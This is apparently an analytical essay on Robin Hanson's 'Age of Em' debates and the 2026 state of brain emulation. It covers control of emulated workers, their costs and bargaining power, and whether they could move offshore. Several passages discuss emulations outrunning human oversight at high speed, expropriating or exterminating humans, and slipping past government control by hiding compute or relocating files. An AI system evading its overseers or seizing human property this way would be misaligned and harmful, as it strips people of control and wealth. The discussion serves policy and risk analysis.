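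Alexander worries that owners would produce obedience by altering minds instead of choosing obedient ones. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects, so its owner could give it the equivalent of a strong stimulant all day, or control its sense of reward with a switch. Alexander thinks this would be worse than slavery, because the worker might never again want to think about anything except its task. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, friendships and wandering thoughts make people better at their jobs. A worker whose attention never drifts may miss a problem that nobody told it to look for. This reply is convincing for managers and engineers, but less so for the hour-long tasks that Hanson gives to spurs, because the employer could have another emulation look for problems.

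Human owners would find it hard to supervise even perfectly docile workers. Caplan compares the owners to shareholders in a car company, who control it without assembling cars. Hanson replied in a comment that shareholders have rather little control over public companies. The difference in speed makes this worse, because, as Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan, an owner who checked on workers once a day would be leaving them alone for years of their own time. Workers running at a thousand times human speed would experience nearly three years between daily checks and a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings. They would take their orders from other emulations, so docility keeps humans in control only if every manager in between is just as loyal to the owner.

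### Ownership and force

Caplan thinks most emulations would in effect be slaves. He argues that few humans would sympathise with a machine, so the law wouldn't protect emulations and self-interested owners could threaten them. Owners in the past had to guess what each slave could do. If an owner threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below that of the top tenth, he would have to kill nine slaves out of ten. But copies of one person have the same abilities, so an owner could test a few dozen and punish any other copy that did worse. Caplan adds that fear can motivate even complex work if the workers can't leave, and cites the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons under threat of execution.

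In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answers by treating control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. Slave owners historically took all three for work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. Where a job needed judgement, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some of what they earned. Hanson thinks most emulation jobs would be complex, so an owner would gain little by enslaving an emulation rather than lending it the price of its hardware and letting it choose its own work. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans would kill the people scanned, so either those people expect decent treatment for their copies or somebody has to kill them against their will.

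The volunteers' expectations protect their copies only while the law also protects them. Hanson concedes that attitudes might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

He also argues that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of this survey were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. A society can evidently keep a large enslaved workforce when its government helps enforce slavery.

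Henry Farrell, a political scientist writing in Washington Monthly, thought Hanson had never settled whether emulations were free agents or slaves. In some passages they can discover that they are enslaved and refuse to work, while in others whether they are slaves makes little difference to the forecast. Farrell blamed an economist's habit of putting markets before hierarchy. As an alternative, he pointed to Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which the techniques that create copied minds also reshape and break them, and support vast hierarchies of exploitation.

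Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand determine the price of work but not who owns the worker, which partly answers Farrell's objection. Enslaved and free accountants might cost the same to run, and firms would then hire the same number whichever kind they were. But a free accountant, unlike an enslaved one, may be able to sue, vote or move to another country. Farrell's objection therefore doesn't rule out low wages, but anyone forecasting the politics has to specify whether the workers are enslaved or free.

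### A small risk repeated a hundred times

Caplan's most striking argument concerns emulations with human personalities. He supposes that each generation of them has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, and concludes that the chance in one human year is around 40 percent. If q is the risk in each generation and n is the number of generations in a year, the chance that at least one generation does it is

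1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.005, the result reaches 40 percent when n is about 102. Caplan doesn't give this value of n, but his argument implies it. At a thousand times human speed, emulations would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, so 102 generations in that time would each last less than ten of the emulations' own years. The table keeps that speed and the 0.5 percent risk, and changes only the length of a generation.

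| Length of a generation, in the emulations' own years | Generations in a calendar year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% |

Hanson forecasts useful careers of about a hundred years. Caplan could defend his figure by assuming faster emulations, since 25-year generations would fit it if the emulations ran at about 2,500 times human speed.

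The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as equal and independent. Suppose instead that there is an 80 percent chance that the emulations' institutions make expropriation impossible, and a 20 percent chance that each generation has a 2.5 percent chance of carrying it out. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over 102 generations is about 18 percent instead of 40. But Caplan expects the danger to grow as emulations lose their social ties to humans, which would make the total higher.

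Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee. He didn't dispute the arithmetic, although Caplan asked him directly whether it was wrong. They debated again at the Soho Forum in October 2016, and Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. Spread evenly over 102 generations, that upper limit is 0.35 percent per generation, not far below Caplan's 0.5 percent, although Caplan's figure was for expropriation and Hanson's was for extermination. Both men thought that human-like emulations could pose a serious danger to humans within a year.

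### Whether humans would keep their income

Emulations might not need force to take humans' wealth. The risk researcher Seth Baum argued in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Futures, 2017) that they would be so much smarter than humans, and so eager for profit, that they would trick, threaten or entice humans into giving it up. Humans would then die out or barely survive on whatever the emulations left them. Baum therefore objected to the suggestion in *The Age of Em* of subsidies to speed the transition.

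Hanson answered in *Baum on Age of Em* that clever people have never taken everything from the rest. The link between intelligence and wealth is weak, and retired people keep large fortunes although they are weaker than the young in most ways. But younger people also rely on the laws that protect the retired. Hanson expects emulations to need similar laws for their own slow retirees, which would give them a reason not to rob human retirees. That reason would be much weaker if copy families looked after their retirees privately.

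Humans could also lose control without anyone cheating them. Hanson expects their share of total wealth to shrink because they invest less well than emulations and spend more of their returns. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth, and over two years their wealth doubles 20 times while emulations' wealth doubles 24 times. Humans would be a million times richer but would own only 36 percent, and emulations could outvote them in companies that humans used to control. Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, avoids this result by assuming that emulations own nothing. Whether humans stay in charge may therefore depend on whether the law lets emulations own property.

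Human investors would also lose much of their capital if a few large bombs destroyed the emulations' crowded cities, a danger Baum warned of in the Scientific American article *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*

### Three kinds of control

Caplan's claim that humans would stay in charge combines an owner's power over an emulation with a government's power over owners. His critics add the power of emulations to govern themselves. Any one of these powers could exist in a country without the others.

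An owner controls a copy by holding its file and the computer it runs on. The owner can increase this control by testing copies, threatening them or altering their minds, and this is the kind of power that Caplan and Alexander describe best. It weakens the government's power over the owner. Hanson's John Smith had to worry that one of his 10,000 hidden workers might report him, but an owner whose copies are perfectly docile does not. Docile emulations could therefore make a few human owners very powerful and leave everyone else, including voters and officials, with little influence over those owners.

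A government that wants to control owners also has to act in time. If a legislature takes six months to pass a law, emulations running at a thousand times human speed experience a 500-year wait. Human officials would have to leave most decisions to their own emulations. Hanson thinks governing this way would make strong central rule easier, since a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put copies in positions of trust. Short-lived police copies could do the work of Shulman's forgetful inspectors. The government would have to be sure its own emulations were loyal, just as private owners would.

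Emulations that govern themselves need legal rights or enough power to do without them. McCluskey asked what would stop them from starting companies and becoming rich before humans could react. Caplan would answer that they can't own anything, but somebody has to enforce that rule at their speed. If they do gain political rights, Hanson expects shifting coalitions of copy families to dominate firms and cities. He thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly, presumably because a family could make extra copies before an election. Votes weighted by speed might work, but only with intrusive monitoring.

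A family of copies that governs itself may not give its members much freedom. The family could decide which copies to run, when to end them and which jobs they take, and an individual copy might have no more say than it would under an outside owner.

### What a replaceable worker can threaten

A human worker with a rare skill can ask for more money because the employer loses the skill if she leaves. An employer that can lawfully run another copy of an emulation keeps the skill when the emulation leaves. Hanson expects that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. If an hour of work is worth $4, five minutes is worth about 33 cents. An employer could replace an emulation that threatened to quit over pay with its latest saved copy and lose little more than those 33 cents. If the latest copy were 40 working hours old, the loss would be $160. A single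 emulation's bargaining power is therefore roughly the value of what it has learned since its employer last saved it.

Starting the saved copy may not end the dispute, because it has the same mind and may soon reach the same conclusion. The employer could keep restarting it, change whatever caused the complaint, or hire from another family. An individual emulation that demanded better laws from its government would also be replaceable, since its departure would free a computer for another emulation.

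A whole family has more power, as long as it can forbid the use of its saved copies. Hanson expects each family to negotiate over labour as a group, much like a trade union. Competition limits this power. Hanson told Gizmodo that two productive emulations competing for a type of job are enough to keep pay for that job close to the cost of hardware and training.

Suppose training an equally good rival would cost $50 million. An employer who needs 100,000 workers could replace the whole family for $500 a worker, so the family can't demand much more than that. If the employer needs only 100 workers, replacing them would cost $500,000 each, and the family can demand a great deal. Families in specialised trades would therefore have far more bargaining power than those in mass employment. Hanson also expects some emulations to let anyone copy them for any task, which would weaken strikes in every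 trade they know.

Whether a threat to leave the country is credible depends on the same conditions. A family that leaves has to remove its saved copies or stop others from running them, and a government could respond by making it legal to run them without consent. A company that owns the only trained copies can withdraw them more easily, and the owner of a data centre can refuse to run anyone's copies. If a single worker leaves but its saved copy stays behind, the country can run that copy in the worker's place.

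## 2008 to 2026: the state of brain emulation and its running cost

Hanson and his critics were arguing about emulations that think as well as the people they copy, keep learning and cost little to run. By December 2026 nobody had built such an emulation of any animal. Even if a firm obtained a human emulation, it would struggle to afford running it, because a rough 2026 estimate puts the cost of the computers at about $40,000 an hour.

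### What changed after the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey became the field's roadmap. At the time, the only complete connectome (a map of a brain's neurons and their connections) was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers could record a few hundred neurons at once with electrodes, or a few thousand by imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that by 2025 recordings captured about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. Mapping had advanced further, from the worm to the fruit fly, which has nearly 500 times as many neurons.

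Mapping also became much cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100. That is still far too expensive for large brains, since at that rate mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

Most of the money spent on mapping a brain goes on proofreading, in which people correct the mistakes that software makes when tracing neurons. The project that mapped a female fly's brain needed 33 person-years of proofreading for about 140,000 neurons. Human neurons are larger than a fly's and have more complicated shapes. In the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace neurons, about one cubic millimetre, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected.

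Schons, a contributor to the 2025 review, expects these costs to fall quickly. *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Laboratories can expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, enough to trace its connections with ordinary light microscopes. They can also make each neuron glow in a distinct colour, and AI can do much of the proofreading.

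That budget allows about $1.40 per neuron, one-seventieth of what the zebrafish work cost per neuron. Nobody has shown that the new methods work together on a whole mouse brain, and the larger mouse projects under way in 2025 aimed to map only 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What Schons expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | First emulations within years |
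| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Connectome in about five years for $100 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds | First emulation in the next few decades |

Recording neural activity is harder than mapping the wiring. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. Researchers set those values by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a living brain, and they don't have enough recordings. Nobody has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts recorded about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, usually too slowly to catch individual signals.

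Light scatters so much in a mouse's brain that microscopes can resolve single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will have to work out rules in small animals for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply them to mammals. Nobody knows whether the rules will carry over, so a complete human connectome could exist for years before anyone could make it run properly.

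Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. Forecasts that emulation is a few decades away assume that the effort stays fairly small, so a government that believed the economic argument could bring it about sooner by spending more.

### The virtual fly

Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (8 March 2026) that the start-up Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked to food, stopped to groom dust off its antennae, and ate. Andregg wrote that it had "91% behavior accuracy".

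That number probably describes something narrower. Eon used an earlier brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which had no body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, that model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, and the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming. If Andregg's figure comes from those tests, it shows that the model predicts the effects of switching particular neurons on or off, not that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91 percent of the time.

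Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account. The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. When the simulated leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model, and the signal spreads through about 50 million connections. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, turns those commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses in the next cycle.

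The brain model determines roughly when the simulated fly turns, walks, grooms or eats, but it doesn't compute how to move the six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The simulation also included the fly's visual system, but Eon called its activity "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

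The fly also can't learn. Eon says that plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states are "largely missing", so a hungry fly and a well-fed one would respond to sugar the same way. It also says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Outside assessments of Eon's claim are limited. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* mainly relayed the claim and compared the work to OpenWorm, an older project to simulate the worm's 302 neurons. In *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, a post about whether the fly might feel pain, Braathen first assumed that Eon had fully copied a fly's brain, then doubted it after reading the company's explanation. Schons points out that most of the brain was inactive in the feeding test of Shiu's model, which also could not fly, socialise or sing. But Schons isn't fully independent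 of Eon, since Shiu helped write the 2025 review, worked on the virtual fly and owns shares in the company.

The demonstration is still an advance over a static wiring map. With very simple model neurons, the connections alone were enough to reproduce parts of a few behaviours, most of them close to reflexes. Paid work depends much more on memory and learning, which the model leaves out.

### New maps and statistical models

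Better maps could let engineers replace some of the hand-chosen links in Eon's virtual fly with a real fly's circuits. In June 2026 researchers published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. Earlier maps had left out how the brain interacts with the body, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Each map shows a nervous system at one moment, so it can't show how connections change when a fly learns.

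Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to model the human brain in a very different way, by training an AI model on brain imaging. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the institute announced in November that it would collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The article adds that it is unclear whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful.

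The result would be a statistical model that learns which patterns of brain activity tend to follow which sights, sounds and tasks, much as a weather model might learn from old records without simulating every gust of wind. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes one scanner that locates activity to within about a millimetre and another that times it to the millisecond. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of the human sample described above. Many different arrangements of those synapses could produce the same reading, so the scan can't recover what a particular person has stored in them. The institute hopes that combining both scanners with records of behaviour will yield much finer detail, but calls this a hypothesis.

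Other "digital brain" projects have similar aims. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) is coordinating one, funded by Meta, that aims to build a model that responds to a picture with the same activity as a human brain. Stanford Medicine (2025) announced an AI model of the part of the mouse brain that handles vision.

These models could be very useful in medicine, and an AI company might learn something from them. But an employer who wants a copy of a particular tax lawyer needs that lawyer's knowledge, and about 140 hours of brain scans per person would capture little of it.

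### A worker that cannot learn

Existing models of whole brains mostly keep their connections fixed. In a living brain, signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, but synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. These slower changes are called plasticity, and without them a brain can't form new memories.

The field's definitions of brain emulation don't always require the ability to learn. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write on their review's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that a minimal emulation must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types, and must run on the timescale of neurons' signals. They don't list learning. Schons's own list does include plasticity, and he says that no existing model has everything on it. A laboratory could therefore meet one definition of a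 human emulation with a system that can't learn and that no employer would want.

A detailed 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong suggests that an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Even Shulman's disposable workers, which last about an hour, would need synapses that can change in order to remember what they did at the start of the hour. Without them, an emulated accountant would not remember page one of a contract by the time it reached page ten.

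Language models also run with fixed connections, but they can complete long tasks because the text of the task stays in their input, available at every step. A brain has no equivalent and relies on changes to its synapses. The accountant could take notes, but would have to keep rereading them, even to remember what the job was.

Longer jobs require an emulation that can learn. Most of an experienced worker's value comes from years of learning, and an emulation that can't learn has only the skills its original had when scanned. Its owner couldn't teach it a new tax code, or train it once and copy the result. Hanson's copy families and Shulman's superorganisms both depend on such training, so neither could form.

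Getting plasticity slightly wrong could be worse than leaving it out. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all alter how people learn, and according to the memo, small errors in an emulation would probably have similar effects on its mood, learning and personality. A firm might test an emulation for a day, find it excellent and run 10,000 copies, then see all of them become unreliable in the same way after three months.

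The rules of plasticity are hard to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't examine a synapse, let the animal learn for a week and examine it again. The memo proposes growing neurons in a laboratory, stimulating them in different ways and destroying each one to see what changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. The work might need to be paid for only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes.

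### What one emulation would cost to run

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the most complete simulation of a human brain so far, with 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to compute. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and included only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses, so the simulation tested the computers rather than reproducing a particular person's brain.

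The LessWrong memo estimates what a more realistic model would need. It describes its detailed calculations, which were written largely with the help of Claude, an AI model, as rough. They start from 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, before adding long-term plasticity.

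Most of those updates would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, it does far less arithmetic, and memory becomes the limit. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, including the extra information needed for learning, and the memo puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The memo's estimate for one emulation running at human speed is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central value of 20,000.

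Storing the full three-petabyte state would take 37,500 chips, so only the top of the range is enough. The central estimate assumes that engineers can reduce the state to about 2 petabytes by deleting the weakest synapses, and the lowest assumes they can reduce it to 1 petabyte. According to the memo, nobody has validated this in a realistic brain model. If the weak synapses turn out to hold memories, the cost roughly doubles. The review's website gives a similar range of 1 to 3 petabytes, but this is weak confirmation because the memo took much of its data from the review.

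The memo uses $2 an hour as the 2026 price of renting an H100. With N chips at p dollars per chip-hour, an emulation costs Np dollars an hour. To bring that down to a target T, costs have to halve this many times:

log₂(Np / T)

An emulation that needs 20,000 chips, rented at $2 an hour each, costs $40,000 an hour to run. That cost would have to fall 800-fold, or halve nearly ten times, to match a professional who earns $50 an hour. Hanson's example of a firm of hidden copies assumed hardware costing $1 a year. Running an emulation all year at current prices would cost about $350 million, which would have to halve about 28 times to reach $1. Rental prices change with demand, and the table shows how much this affects the cost.

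| Chips per emulation | Rent per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Halvings to $50 an hour | Halvings to $1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 | 7.6 | 26.4 |
| 20,000 | $1 | $20,000 | 8.6 | 27.4 |
| 20,000 | $2 | $40,000 | 9.6 | 28.4 |
| 20,000 | $4 | $80,000 | 10.6 | 29.4 |
| 40,000 | $4 | $160,000 | 11.6 | 30.4 |

If the rental price were doubled, costs would have to halve only one more time before emulations could compete, so no plausible rental price makes them competitive soon. If costs halve every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model, an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour in 2026 would match a professional who costs $50 an hour in about 2045 and would cost $1 a year in the 2080s. The low wages in Hanson's debate with Hughes would therefore come long after the first emulations.

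Costs might not fall that steadily. Faster processors would help little while memory is the limit. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, which would cut the number of chips by a factor of 3.6, but this saves money only if each chip rents for less than 3.6 times as much. Even if the chips were free, they would still need electricity. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could use up to 14 megawatts, which would cost $1,400 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

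At these prices, an emulation that worked eight hours a day and kept its computers while it rested would cost $120,000 per hour of work, so owners would have a strong reason to prefer Hanson's short-lived copies.

Better software could cut the running cost faster than better chips. Engineers might train a smaller neural network to behave like the emulation. One estimate cited in the memo suggests that doing a brain's useful work takes several hundred times less arithmetic than simulating the brain in detail. But to capture how someone thinks and learns over a year, engineers might first have to run the full emulation for a year, at a cost of $350 million. A network trained only on shorter samples would be closer to an imitation of the person and would share an imitation's weakness in unfamiliar work.

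### Speed and numbers

Hanson assumed that an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed. But on the memo's hardware, memory costs the same whether the emulation thinks quickly or slowly, so the same chips could run it up to about five times faster for little extra money. That would reduce the cost of an hour's work to about $8,000, still 160 times the professional's hourly pay.

Much higher speeds look impossible on such hardware because all the chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in one millionth of a second, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. The thousandfold speeds behind Hanson's forecasts and Caplan's warning about expropriation would need a different kind of computer. If emulated workers ran at five times human speed, a human owner who checked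 on them once a day would miss only five days of their lives between checks.

Slow retirement would also become more complicated. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would still fill 20,000 chips if its whole mind stayed in fast memory. To make retirement cheap, an operator would have to keep a thousand retirees in ordinary storage and load them into fast memory one at a time.

There would be very few emulations at first. The memo uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. All of them together could run about 2,000 emulated workers in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027, while 1 percent of them could run about 20 and 50. Hanson's firm of 10,000 hidden copies would need five times the world's 2026 supply. At this scale, firms would run out of computers long before copying lowered wages in any large profession.

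### Whether emulation arrives in time

The memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Human emulation probably won't be ready by then. Advanced AI could speed up the research, but the memo still predicts that emulation will arrive at least about a year after artificial general intelligence.

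Some of the remaining work is physical. Researchers would need months to grow neurons and measure how they change. They would then scan at least one mouse and check that the emulated mouse behaved properly before scanning a human, because scanning destroys the brain and a missing chemical marker could not be recovered. Scanning a human brain in a year might take 16,000 microscopes, well over a thousand workers and about $4 billion. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but it would probably take more than a year.

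The forecasts of a few decades depend on how fast AI advances. If it advances quickly, human emulation could arrive much sooner than Schons expects, but it would be less valuable because firms would already have AI that did the same work. If AI stalls, emulation might come first, but without AI's help it would probably take the full few decades.

Spending more on emulation now would barely affect whether it arrives before general AI. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million spent before then would bring emulation forward by about a week. It considers one situation in which a week might matter, where governments halt further AI development just long enough for someone to build emulations. The author puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would also be useful for safety, at about 1 percent.

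## 2000 to 2026: whether emulations could move offshore

An emulation that needs 20,000 chips can move only to a place with 20,000 chips to spare. Whether emulations would move abroad if a government opposed them therefore depends on how easily their files can cross the border, what would stay behind, and who would supply the computers at the destination.

### Who said that emulations would leave

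In 1994 Hanson predicted that some country would develop emulations despite bans elsewhere, but he didn't suggest that working emulations would flee a country because of its laws.

Eugen Leitl, a participant in the 2006 debate between Hanson and Hughes, came closer to the idea that emulations could move offshore. He wrote that governments might want to regulate AI and brain emulations, but "you won't be able to, if they don't want to be regulated". In the part Hanson quoted, Leitl did not say whether they would resist by hiding, fighting or leaving. Hanson's free wage zones would not require workers to move, because the zones would undercut wages elsewhere even if every worker in them had started life there.

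Shulman's 2010 argument about rivalry between countries also doesn't require anyone to move. The only escape he mentions is from deletion, which he expects emulations to try to avoid if they care about their own survival.

Relocation is therefore an inference from their work, and neither Hanson nor Shulman defended it in these texts.

Writers on AI have made the offshore argument openly. Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023) compares AI regulation to the fight against money laundering. In one example, a company wants to influence a neighbouring country's election with false stories, which its own country forbids. It sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses a model from Ireland, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* extends the argument to labour. As AI agents do more of a company's work, more of its workforce can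 "hop between datacentres", and the company can choose more freely which government to operate under.

In both cases the owner decides to move. An emulation might accept lower pay to live under better laws, but only if it controls its own file and can afford the computers at its destination. Hardly any could at $40,000 an hour. So for a long time after the first emulations, whoever paid for the hardware would decide where they ran.

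### What a country loses when a file leaves

Human emigrants take their skills with them. When an operator sends an emulation abroad, the original file remains until somebody deletes it. A government that has a stored copy and the computers to run it can therefore keep using the emulation, though no longer exclusively.

At an assumed $20 a terabyte, the drives to hold a 4-petabyte emulation would cost $80,000, only as much as running it for two hours. A government afraid of losing its best emulated engineers could therefore require employers to deposit a copy of each one every month. But it would have to be willing to run those copies against their wishes, which is forced labour. Each copy would also lack whatever the engineer had learned since the last deposit.

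The value of exclusive use depends on how rare the skill is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulated chip designer costs $4 an hour to run. No other country has a designer as good, so the owner charges $60 an hour and runs 1,000 copies, half of them for foreign clients. Then one copy reaches another country, where a rival makes more copies, and competition cuts the price to $5. The owner loses $55,000 an hour. Domestic clients save half of that, so the country as a whole loses $27,500 an hour. If the emulation that leaves is instead an accountant whose wage has already fallen to running cost, the country loses almost nothing.

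A government that wants to keep a skill to itself has to stop every transfer of emulations with that skill, because a single copy abroad can be used to make more.

A country could lose far more through investment going elsewhere, even if no one flees. Suppose its existing data centres stay full, but owners put all their new computers in a more permissive country. The strict country's share of the world's computers would then halve each time the world's stock doubled, whether that took a year or a month. A government worried about relocation should therefore pay at least as much attention to where companies plan their next data centres as to which files cross its borders.

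### Four days to send, 14 megawatts to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a record of the brain's wiring alone takes up about 2 petabytes, and the full running state 3 to 5. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second can send 4 petabytes in 3.7 days. A fast household connection of 1 gigabit a second would need about a year.

The emulation changes while it runs, so the operator has to pause it during the transfer or send the changes afterwards. If the operator paused it and left its computers idle for the whole 3.7 days, about $3.6 million worth of computer time would go unused.

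Only one copy of an emulation has to be sent abroad, because the new host can copy it locally. Moving a million accountants who are all copies of one emulation therefore takes no more transmission time than moving one.

Running them is much harder. One emulation uses 14 megawatts before cooling, enough to supply roughly 12,000 American homes. A thousand emulations would need 14 gigawatts, the output of about fourteen large nuclear reactors. They would also need 20 million chips, half the H100-equivalents that would exist at the end of 2026 under the memo's forecast.

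A company could send the file of its best emulated worker abroad within a week, but then wait years for somebody to build enough data centres to run a workforce of copies. It could try to outbid the companies already using existing chips, but most of them would be running AI that did similar work for much less. Even if the home government failed to stop the file from leaving, it might still have plenty of time to respond before the new site produced much.

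### Distance at a thousand times human speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message sent over 10,000 kilometres of fibre and its reply take about 100 milliseconds in total. Two people talking at that distance would hardly notice the delay, but an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience it as about 100 seconds. Hanson wrote in 1994 that such delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads.

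An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would need answers within a tenth of a millisecond for them to seem as prompt as they do to two humans talking across that distance, so its colleagues would have to be within 10 kilometres. Phones and email haven't stopped people and firms from crowding into cities, and fast emulations would have a much stronger reason to do the same. Hanson told Gizmodo that he expected them to gather in a few huge cities of dense hardware.

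A cluster like this gives the local government some power over its members. Suppose a worker produces 30 percent more there than it would alone on another continent. The government can then take up to 23 percent of the worker's output before the worker would gain by leaving. The government loses this power if a large group leaves together, or if new investment abroad creates a bigger cluster. The new city would then have the advantage, and the old one would struggle to win its workers back.

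At first, distance would matter much less. On the hardware of 2026 an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a human, so a delay of 100 milliseconds would feel like half a second. It could serve clients on other continents without much trouble. It might also do physical work there, since Hanson suggested that uploads could keep their brains in one place and operate distant bodies. A country that had banned emulations might therefore still have foreign ones doing jobs such as roof repair within its borders, though it could inspect the robots they used.

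### Between too expensive and too easy to hide

Emulations become stronger competitors and easier to hide as they become cheaper to run. But they could undercut human workers before they are easy to hide, because they may still use enough electricity to be noticed.

The table starts from the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour and 14 megawatts, and assumes that cost and power use fall in step.

| Fall in cost and power | Cost per hour | Power for one emulation | Power for 10,000 |
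|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 14 megawatts | 140 gigawatts |
| 800-fold | $50 | 17.5 kilowatts | 175 megawatts |
| 10,000-fold | $4 | 1.4 kilowatts | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4 cents | 14 watts | 140 kilowatts |

At $50 an hour, an emulation can compete with a well-paid professional, but 10,000 of them need a data centre too large for any government to overlook. At $4 an hour, they undercut most workers in rich countries, but 10,000 together still use as much power as a single emulation does at the start. They could run on the electricity of about 120 American homes only at 4 cents an hour, when each uses less power than a living brain.

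In between, emulations would be worth having and hard to hide. If costs halve every two years, they take about seven years to fall from $50 to $4, and another thirteen to reach 4 cents. Governments could use that time to register data centres and negotiate with each other. But if emulated engineers improved computers so quickly that costs halved every two months, the whole fall from $50 to 4 cents would take less than two years. If prices fell faster than power use, emulations would remain hard to hide even after they became very cheap.

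The claim that countries could neither resist emulations nor control them fits 2026. In 2000, a country might have had good reason to want emulations and still have been able to find every place that ran them.

### Why HavenCo failed

Some people have already tried to put computers beyond the reach of governments. In 2000, as Grimmelmann recounts in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, a group of American entrepreneurs launched HavenCo on an old antiaircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates had taken over the platform in the 1960s and proclaimed it an independent country called Sealand. HavenCo planned to keep servers there for gamblers, dissidents and anyone else whose material a government might censor. It went offline in 2008.

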